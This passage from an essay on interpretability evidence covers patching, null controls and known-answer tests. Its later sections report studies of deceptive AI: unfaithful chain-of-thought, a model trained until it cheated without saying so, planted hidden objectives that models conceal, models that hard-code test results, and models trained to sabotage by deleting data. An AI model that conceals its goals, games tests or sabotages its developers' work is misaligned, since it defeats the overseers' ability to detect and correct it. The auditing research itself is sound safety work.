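Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it included explanations most people would accept, and that the examples in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that if its three units are described in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction becomes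 the one that carries the signal.

They answer that this isn't possible in GPT-2 without mixing together separate components. They also consider whether the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which would also explain why patching the whole layer does nothing. They think this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every such layer between two communicating components would have to contain a cancelling pair. Their case seems stronger for GPT-2 than for the toy network. Researchers who patch a direction can also patch the whole component with little extra computation, and should explain the difference if only the direction has an effect.

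### Relevance and role

If patching a head changes the answer from Mary to John, the head might store the name, its position, or a general signal that something has been repeated. It might also just make the name movers' attention less selective. The head would be causally relevant to the answer in each case, but its role would be different.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose principles, drawn partly from the history of neuroscience, for keeping such conclusions apart. They say researchers should treat it as a hypothesis that neurons, features or circuits are the right things to study. Researchers need further evidence to show that a network uses the information found in it, or to show what a part does once they know that it affects behaviour. They can know what each part does and still not know how the parts depend on one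 another. They should also check which aspects of the explanation hold in other conditions or in retrained copies of the network. All of these conclusions depend on how the researchers measured the effect.

To identify a part's role, a researcher has to say what operation the part performs and predict which quantities further along should change and which should not. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads that steer the name movers. They changed the repeated name and its position separately and found that both mattered, but the position mattered more.

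Hu and colleagues illustrate how parts depend on one another with mice planning a movement. Each half of the brain has a region whose activity during a delay predicts which way the mouse will move. The two regions might work independently, duplicate each other or support each other. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its planning activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. So the intact side seems to have restored the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. Removing GPT-2's name movers and their backups, separately and together, would similarly test how they depend on each other.

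The principles are sensible, though few are new, and they don't set a standard for how much evidence each step needs. They still help in reading papers. For example, an author who patches a feature and then writes that the model "uses it to represent deception" has inferred the feature's role from evidence only of its relevance.

### Explanations in a model's own words

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, and Barez and colleagues count this kind of self-interpretation as one of six directions in current interpretability research. If the descriptions were accurate, asking for them would be much easier than tracing circuits, but Lindsey and colleagues found one that wasn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the circuit estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it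 described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a plausible account of how someone might have done it.

Researchers can test such accounts without looking inside the model by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, such as one saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, though models occasionally switch answers at random. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

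In an early test of this kind, in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the right answer was always A. Models began to favour A, but of 426 explanations that supported these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern. Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits hints that the models used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so brevity didn't explain the omissions.

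At these rates, a model's silence about a hint is weak evidence that it didn't use the hint. If a model never mentions a hint it hasn't used, the probability of silence is 1 when it didn't use the hint and 0.75 when it did, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Someone who starts with even odds should then be about 57% confident that the model ignored the hint, or about 62% for R1.

Later in 2025, researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that the low rates came partly from the choice of hints. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down. When METR used hints that took several steps to decode, the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the decoding. Written reasoning may therefore be a much better guide to work that a model can't do without writing than to simple influences on its answer.

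Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found far lower rates of unfaithfulness in another test the same year. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then the same question with the places reversed. They looked for pairs where a model contradicted itself by consistently giving the same answer to both questions, with an argument for each. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%. These results are compatible with the 25%, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and could detect a problem only when the answers contradicted each other.

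Neither test shows whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by intervening on the reasoning, either cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and then letting the model continue. The answer usually changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that on those other tasks the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

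Training can also make stated reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to do so. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it was going to. Researchers would have to repeat a hint test after such training, because the earlier result would be weak evidence about the retrained model.

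## Whether a method finds explanations where there is nothing to explain

To work out a likelihood ratio, researchers need to know how often they would get the same result if their explanation were false. They usually have to guess, but sometimes they can find out by running their whole method on something they know lacks what they are looking for. This is called a null control, and the best-known example used a dead fish.

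### A salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 3.8-pound salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They bought the fish dead from a market, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

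The scanner divides the volume it records into small blocks called voxels. For each voxel, the team tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during the rests between them. They used a common threshold, p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response should pass one time in a thousand. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should have passed by chance. In fact, sixteen passed, and several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

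Sixteen voxels passed, more than the eight expected by chance, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because the software blends each one with those around it. False positives therefore tend to come in clumps. Even if the voxels had been independent, the probability that at least one would pass by chance was 1 − 0.999^8064, or about 99.97%. So a researcher who claims that some part of the brain responds to the photographs, and accepts any voxel that passes as support, would almost certainly find support in a living brain or a dead one, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1.

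The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number, which here gives about 0.000006, but it can miss real responses. The team used two less strict methods. One limits the probability of even a single false positive in the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither left any active voxels in the salmon, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

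Most published brain-scan studies already corrected for multiple comparisons. In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues counted the studies that five journals had published in 2008, and their figures add up to 347 of 490 (71%) with a correction. At one conference session, though, only 9 of 42 presenters had used one. The salmon result is therefore evidence against the large minority of analyses that omitted the correction, rather than against brain scanning in general.

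### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can create a network with nothing learned to explain by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this to test saliency maps. They randomised an image classifier one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each step. Maps that showed how strongly each pixel affected the output changed a great deal, as they should. Maps from a popular refinement called guided backpropagation hardly changed. They still outlined the animal in the picture, much as an edge detector would, even though an edge detector contains no information about the classifier.

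Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared the trained models with three kinds of untrained or randomised copy. They also included a control that kept the trained weights but received new random numbers each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

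The team trained autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. As usual, a language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages also activated it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The team's published examples from two early layers of the largest model score between 0.84 and 0.99 for the trained network and between 0.46 and 0.57 for the control. If the method detected only what a network had learned, the randomised networks should have scored like the control, but in the largest model their average results overlapped with the trained network's. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

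The features differed between the networks. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, machines for practising medical tasks or running shoes. Another, from a randomised network, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. A feature that responds to a single word is often easy to describe, so it can score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. In the trained network, this spread increased in later layers, and some widely spread features still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised networks, features with more spread usually had worse descriptions. The trained network therefore contained something that the others lacked, which the average score did not show.

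A random network also isn't quite as dead as the salmon, because text goes into it and text has structure. Suppose the numbers that represent a word, x, are a sum of a few out of many possible properties. We can write this as x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each property is present and is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is the same as before, so an autoencoder that recovers it from the random layer has found something real about the text, but not about anything the network has learned. The control is consistent with this, since scores fell to chance when words no longer had consistent representations. Real networks do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random layers may also make their input look sparser than it was, but they did not establish which effect matters more. Either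 way, this supports the features as descriptions of language, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model learned about deception.

Part of the autoencoder can also be random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes training autoencoders on ordinary trained models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The best of these scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively, for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

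This comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks. In the version that came closest to matching a normal autoencoder, each dictionary entry could turn up to about 37 degrees away from its random starting direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the team fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the score for detecting concepts stayed at 0.70, the same as for a normal autoencoder with the same settings. The team's explanation is that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

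### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects such cases and adds a small one. Méloux and colleagues randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they found the main directions along which the activations varied and tested whether any correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold. The team had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and expected that doing so would remove these correlations.

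A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably not remove this result, because a word like "terrible" enters the network as the same numbers every time, and random layers scramble those numbers without erasing them. The probe can therefore learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about films.

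Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure that people often treat as one. All of them could affect someone who uses a probe to study sentiment.

| Failure | Example with a sentiment probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of reviews would have given a different answer | More data, repeated runs, correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | The network stores sentiment in a form that no probe of this type can read well | Reporting how badly even the best probe does |
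| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit the results equally well | More varied interventions, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The probe shows that sentiment can be read from the activations, but the researcher claims that the network works it out | Comparison with randomised networks |

Voxels in the salmon appeared active because of estimation error. The results of probing the random BERT mainly risk misleading people who claim more than they measured. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the most serious of the four problems because better statistics cannot remove it.

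### Testing against random copies

A researcher can turn the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The method runs once on the trained network and once on each of B randomised copies, and every run gets a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value. With 20 copies it is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the 5% level. With 100 copies it is about 0.0099.

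Twenty copies are therefore enough, but only if the trained network beats all of them. If one copy does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty are also too few for testing many things separately. Testing all 12 layers of BERT and dividing the threshold by 12 requires at least 239 copies, and the same correction for 16,384 features requires more than 300,000. It takes much less computation to repeat the whole search on each random copy and compare the trained network's best result with each copy's best result. Twenty copies can then be enough again, because each copy had as many chances to produce a fluke as the trained network did.

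Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but the team could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies on any layer, though they came closer on the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since the input words already carry much of it.

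What a researcher randomises should depend on the claim. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) had already used the same formula, but it left the network alone and replaced parts of the input with plausible substitutes. In one photograph of two impala, a popular explanation method marked the left one as the reason for the network's answer, "impala". Painting out that animal hardly changed the network's confidence, but painting out the one on the right reduced it sharply. Anyone looking at the explanation would probably have accepted it, since it did mark an impala.

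### Why a random network is easy to beat

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with a randomised network a low bar. A random language model can't continue a sentence, so nearly anything that training adds could make the trained network score better. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" separates deceitful passages from honest ones far better than any feature in 20 randomised copies of the network. The researcher can conclude that the result depends on training, and not only on the method, the network's architecture and the text. But a feature that responds to secrecy might beat the random copies just as easily, and the network might not use the feature at all.

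A stricter test needs a null that lacks only the thing in dispute. For the "deception" label, that would be a network that had learned everything about language except deception, and nobody knows how to make one. Researchers can get closer by randomising less. They can reset a single block of layers, use a copy of the network saved partway through training, or shuffle the labels that a probe learns from. Some of these checks take almost no compute, even for a large model.

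Earlier researchers had found that a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations when the model was given the place's name. That might mean that the model builds a kind of map as it processes the name. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a small Pythia model by randomising its layers but keeping the trained numbers that represent each word. A probe using those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and still about 38% after the numbers had passed through all the random layers. Much of the apparent map was therefore present before the model did any processing.

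The trained model's last layers still beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, though the random copies differed so little from one another that even a modest improvement would be many standard deviations. The result is strong evidence that the trained layers add to the geographic information in the word representations. A comparison with a fully random network could not have shown this, because that network would have lost those representations too.

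Interventions also need null controls. When researchers allow a very flexible match between a program and a network, even interchange interventions can seem to confirm that the program explains a random network.

### Controls where nothing can be randomised

Epidemiologists can't randomly assign people's weights, but they can look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. In 2010, Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues urged them to use negative controls, as laboratory biologists do. In the laboratory, this means repeating an experiment without its essential ingredient and checking that the result disappears.

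Flu vaccination in old people is one example. Many studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die in winter. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues examined the records of 72,527 Americans aged 65 or over and compared deaths at different times of year. Vaccinated people's risk of death was 0.39 times that of unvaccinated people before the flu season, 0.56 times during it and 0.74 times after it. The vaccine therefore appeared most protective before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent.

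The vaccine can't have prevented deaths from flu before the flu arrived. More likely, people who were already close to death didn't get vaccinated, and this difference between the groups faded as the frailest people died. If it faded steadily, the ratio in the middle of the period would be around 0.54 even if the vaccine had no effect on deaths. The observed 0.56 is therefore very weak evidence that the vaccine saves lives. But a bias this large could easily hide a modest benefit, so the result isn't evidence that the vaccine is useless either.

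Vinay Prasad and Anupam Jena proposed in 2013 that researchers should choose such checks, which they called prespecified falsification endpoints, before analysing their data. Their main example was proton pump inhibitors, a class of heartburn drugs that several studies had linked to pneumonia. The link was plausible because the drugs reduce stomach acid, which kills bacteria. But when Jena and other colleagues examined insurance records, they found that people who took the drugs also had more osteoarthritis, urinary infections and skin infections. The drugs were unlikely to cause all of these, so the people who took them were probably less healthy to begin with.

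As with preregistration, choosing endpoints in advance stops researchers from picking ones that happen to show no effect. The endpoints also have to be open to the same bias as the main result. Osteoarthritis is a doubtful choice because many people with arthritis take painkillers that can damage the stomach, and doctors prescribe heartburn drugs to protect it. This would link the drugs to arthritis even if the link to pneumonia were real. A badly biased study could also pass if its endpoint had nothing to do with general health. The suspicion about the pneumonia link seems to have been right, since a later trial assigned about 17,600 patients to one of these drugs or to placebo and found no significant difference in pneumonia.

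Economists call similar checks placebo tests. In the early 1990s, Alan Krueger found that Americans who used computers at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who didn't, perhaps because employers valued computer skills. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar gap in Germany, but in 1997 they showed that Germans who used pencils at work also earned considerably more. Employers don't pay extra for skill with a pencil, so at least part of the computer gap probably comes from other differences between desk jobs and other jobs, and between the people who hold them.

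In 2004, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how often a standard method in economics finds an effect of a law that was never passed. When some American states pass a law and others don't, economists often compare how wages change in the two groups. Bertrand and her colleagues took 21 years of data on women's wages, picked half the states at random and pretended they had passed a law in a randomly chosen year. A test at the 5% level should find an effect of these placebo laws about 5% of the time, but the usual calculation found one up to 45% of the time. This calculation treated each year as new information, although a state's wages in one year are much like its wages the year before. When the economists reduced each state's data to one average before the law and one after it, the rate fell to roughly 5%.

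Because a real law can't produce a significant result more than 100% of the time, a significant result from a test with a 45% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The ratio can reach 20 if the false positive rate really is 5%. Economists who read the earlier studies could not tell from the published p-values that the evidence was so weak.

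## Whether methods that succeed on known answers can be trusted on unknown ones

Placebo laws show how often a method finds an effect that isn't there. A method that never found anything would pass that check perfectly, so researchers also need to know whether theirs finds real effects and gets their size right. They can learn this from a known-answer test, in which they run the method on a case whose true explanation they know independently. They hope that a method that does well on such cases will also be right where nobody can check it.

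### A job-training programme

In the 1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave people with very poor job prospects, such as former addicts and women on welfare, up to a year of training and then helped them look for work. A random draw decided who got the training, so the difference between the two groups' later earnings measures its effect. Robert LaLonde used this result to check the statistical methods that economists rely on when they have no experiment.

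*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes LaLonde's test of whether nonexperimental methods could reproduce the results of a training experiment. LaLonde kept the trained people but replaced the randomly chosen controls with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the surveys, and the methods were supposed to correct for such differences. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men. Many of the nonexperimental estimates showed large losses instead. Their standard errors were modest, so an economist who saw only one of these estimates would have had no warning that it was wrong. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in identifying the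 models that came close to the experimental result.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to have solved the problem. They recovered the men's data from old tapes and kept the men whose 1974 earnings were on record. They then compared the trained men with survey members who were about as likely to have entered the programme, judging by their background and past earnings. Their estimates came close to $1,794, the experimental effect in this smaller group.

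Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with a range of newer methods. With one survey, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, yet every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates for that survey all became negative, while the experimental effect for the remaining people was $306, though chance could explain that gap. Most of the estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative. The combination of data that had worked well therefore looks like an outlier.

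Even the successful estimates were partly right by luck. When Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for men with different backgrounds, the experimental estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817, while those from the comparison with survey members ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. The two averages were almost the same because large errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the training came too late to affect, and every method estimated a large loss. The test required leaving 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the main estimates may be less biased than the placebo estimates. Still, the placebo results would have given an economist without the experiment good reason to distrust even a correct estimate.

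Economists now use this dataset as a standard benchmark, and anyone proposing a new method can look up the answer first. A method's success on it also becomes less impressive as people try more methods.

### Thirty-two drug trials

A single training programme can't show how often a method works. The RCT-DUPLICATE project therefore tested one method, emulating a trial from existing records, on many drug trials. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report on 30 completed trials and two still running. For each, the team designed a study of American insurance claims that matched the trial's patients, drugs and outcomes as closely as the records allowed.

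Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the emulations' and the trials' results was 0.82. According to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?*, the correlation was 0.93 for the trials that the team could emulate closely and 0.53 for the 16 that it couldn't.

According to *Design differences explain variation in results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023), an emulation counted as close if the records captured the outcome and the comparison treatment reasonably well and the trial was free of certain features that insurance data can't reproduce. Some trials began treatment in hospital, which insurance claims don't show. Others made patients stop a drug they were already taking, which ordinary doctors would rarely do. Others tested slow-acting drugs, and patients outside a trial often give up on a drug before it has had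 time to work. An emulation of such a trial answers a slightly different question, so it can disagree with the trial without being biased.

This is encouraging, because a researcher can judge most of these features before seeing any results. But the team only defined "close" afterwards, when it already knew which emulations had failed. Heyard and colleagues also found that the "close" label explained little of the disagreement. On a scale where 1 means the studies differ no more than expected by chance, accounting for the label reduced the disagreement from 1.90 to 1.72. Accounting for three specific features (starting in hospital, stopping an earlier drug and a delayed effect) reduced it to almost exactly 1. However, Heyard and colleagues picked those three by searching 1,024 combinations on only 29 trials, and they call the analysis exploratory.

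A correlation can also make a method look more accurate than it is. If every emulation exaggerated the drug's effect by the same proportion, the correlation could be perfect even though every estimate was wrong.

A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has since applied almost the same definition of closeness to other people's emulations. It compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. In 54 of those 62 pairs (87%), the difference between the two results was small enough to be chance, compared with 30 of the other 44 (68%). Unbiased studies of the same effect should pass that check 95% of the time, so even the close emulations fell somewhat short, and imprecise studies pass it easily. The review isn't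 a fully independent test of the definition, because it includes trials from RCT-DUPLICATE.

Cancer registries have a worse record. When researchers used one to replicate 141 cancer trials, the estimated effects on survival agreed with the trials in only 56% to 70% of analyses, depending on the method. No feature of the trials seemed to predict which ones would agree. A registry may lack the information about patients' health that doctors use to choose a treatment.

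The review also excluded 446 studies because they emulated hypothetical trials, which left no real result to compare them with. People most need the method to work in studies like these. Trusting them because of the 106 means assuming that trials nobody has run resemble those that researchers have chosen to run and emulate. That may well be wrong for a question like the effect of a drug in pregnancy, where both trials and good records are scarce.

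### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Drug trials at least provide a number for comparison, but no experiment will directly show neuroscientists how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

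Neuroscientists often destroy part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the same to a chip, disabling each transistor in turn to see whether three video games would still run. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these stopped only one. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and those that stopped only one game probably did so because that game happened to require them while starting. A neuroscientist using this method might wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

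Some of the other methods gave similarly plausible results. A few transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual system respond to light. But the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain. Another method infers that one region influences another if past activity in the first helps to predict activity in the second. It correctly identified some connections, such as the effect of the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) on its accumulator, where results collect, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

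The best results came from a method that summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these closely followed two important signals in the chip, its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But someone who knew only this would not know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what engineering students learn about it.

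Jonas and Kording argue that the chip should have been an easier case than a brain. It has one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and they could measure and change everything in it. If the methods fail on the chip, Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect them to work better on a brain. They also admit that brains differ from chips in ways that might matter. The brain evolved without a plan, and when part of it is damaged, other regions can sometimes take over. Disabling transistors would have revealed more if experimenters could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as addition, instead of only starting whole games.

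The test has a weakness that LaLonde's doesn't, because Jonas and Kording knew how the chip works and judged for themselves that the results fell short of a satisfying understanding. Nobody gave the same data to neuroscientists who had never seen a circuit diagram and asked them to explain the device. Such a team might have done better by combining the methods and following up the clues, or it might have wrongly concluded that one of the transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

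### Networks with built-in circuits

Researchers who study neural networks can build test cases with known answers. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a network. The program is the correct explanation of that network, so researchers can check whether a method recovers it. But the network is never trained, and its weights look very little like those of a network that learned its task.

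*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 networks that have known circuits but learn their weights, which is meant to make them more like real networks. The training uses interchange interventions, which swap internal activity and which researchers normally use to test an explanation. It rewards the network when each chosen part behaves like the matching step in a program, and penalizes it when other parts affect the answer.

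Researchers have already used the collection to compare methods for finding circuits. A method called ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. It recovered the true circuits much better than an older approach that learns which parts to switch off. A third method uses a mathematical shortcut to estimate the effect of every connection instead of removing each one. It did about as well as ACDC on the collection, and it needs far less computation on a large model.

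*InterpBench* presents these networks as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit here won't give a faithful account of a leading language model. This seems reasonable for methods that look for the kind of circuit built into the networks, but it would not be a fair test of a method designed for something else. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is meant to separate thousands of concepts that share neurons, and in a small network trained on one task, concepts may not share neurons in this way.

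If a benchmark network is trained in the usual way, nobody can be sure that it learned the intended algorithm. Training can force the network to use that algorithm, but the network may then be built differently from ordinary ones. Better engineering can probably reduce this problem, but making it more certain which algorithm the network uses will usually make the network less like an ordinary one.

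### Objectives planted in language models

Auditing games test whether people can find out what a large language model is disposed to do. One team trains a model to have a flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw was an objective to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored the model during training, and the model had also learned to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). With only four teams, the success rate of similar teams on this model could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and human auditors can't repeat the game with the same model once they know its flaw.

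Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) got round this by having AI agents play the game many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for interpretability and for searching the training data were key to winning. But the team had also used this game while developing the agents, and it warns that, despite its precautions, the results may not be representative.

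Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of tests, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, for instance, and another praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. Each model was also trained not to confess its behaviour, by one of two methods, one of which was considerably stronger.

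The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it gave ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, in bulk | 58.0% |
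| Making the model write the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the bulk versions' automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the bulk versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. None of the three most successful tools looks inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders added little on average but helped in some cases. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 in 16 to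 8 in 16, while three other tools got 14 or 15.

Interpretability tools were key to winning one game but of little use in most of another. Differences in the agents and the exact tools may explain part of this. Still, success on one known-answer test didn't carry over even to a similar test with the same sort of planted flaw, let alone to a model whose flaws nobody planted.

The best result in the table is also a reason for caution. Having the model continue plain text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Such a model has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour, so it may well produce something similar when it continues a text. A real model that picked up a bad habit from rewards during training might have no such documents to repeat. With models that had learned from conversations and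 had the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### From evidence to conclusion

An auditor can miss the answer even when a tool reveals the evidence. One of the models cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were a good clue, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for cheating. Such clues are much easier to interpret when one already knows the answer.

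Sheshadri and colleagues found two other reasons for the gap. Agents often ignored a useful tool, and in two-thirds of the runs where they had a tool for making the model continue plain text, they never used it. Tools also misled agents. When agents steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these false confessions. A developer who tested the steering tool only by counting confessions might have thought it worked.

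Developers who report that a method "reveals" hidden objectives usually know what they planted, so they can recognise it in a long list of features. An auditor of a new model has a similar list but doesn't know which entry matters. This disadvantage may shrink as agents improve, since a more capable agent than Haiku might have followed up the programming clue.

All 56 models had something to find, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses among the ten allowed. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller game. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher who normally audits Anthropic's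 models had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations per model.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automatic tester's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall summary omitted them because they were among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

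The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say the result applies only to such overt cases.

### How much a pass or a failure should count

Failure on known cases can lower confidence in a method much more than success raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all auditing methods work on real models. A method that works passes a benchmark of planted behaviours 90% of the time, and one that doesn't work still passes 50% of the time because planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, which raises confidence in the method from 50% to 64%. A failure has a ratio of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, which lowers it from 50% to 17%.

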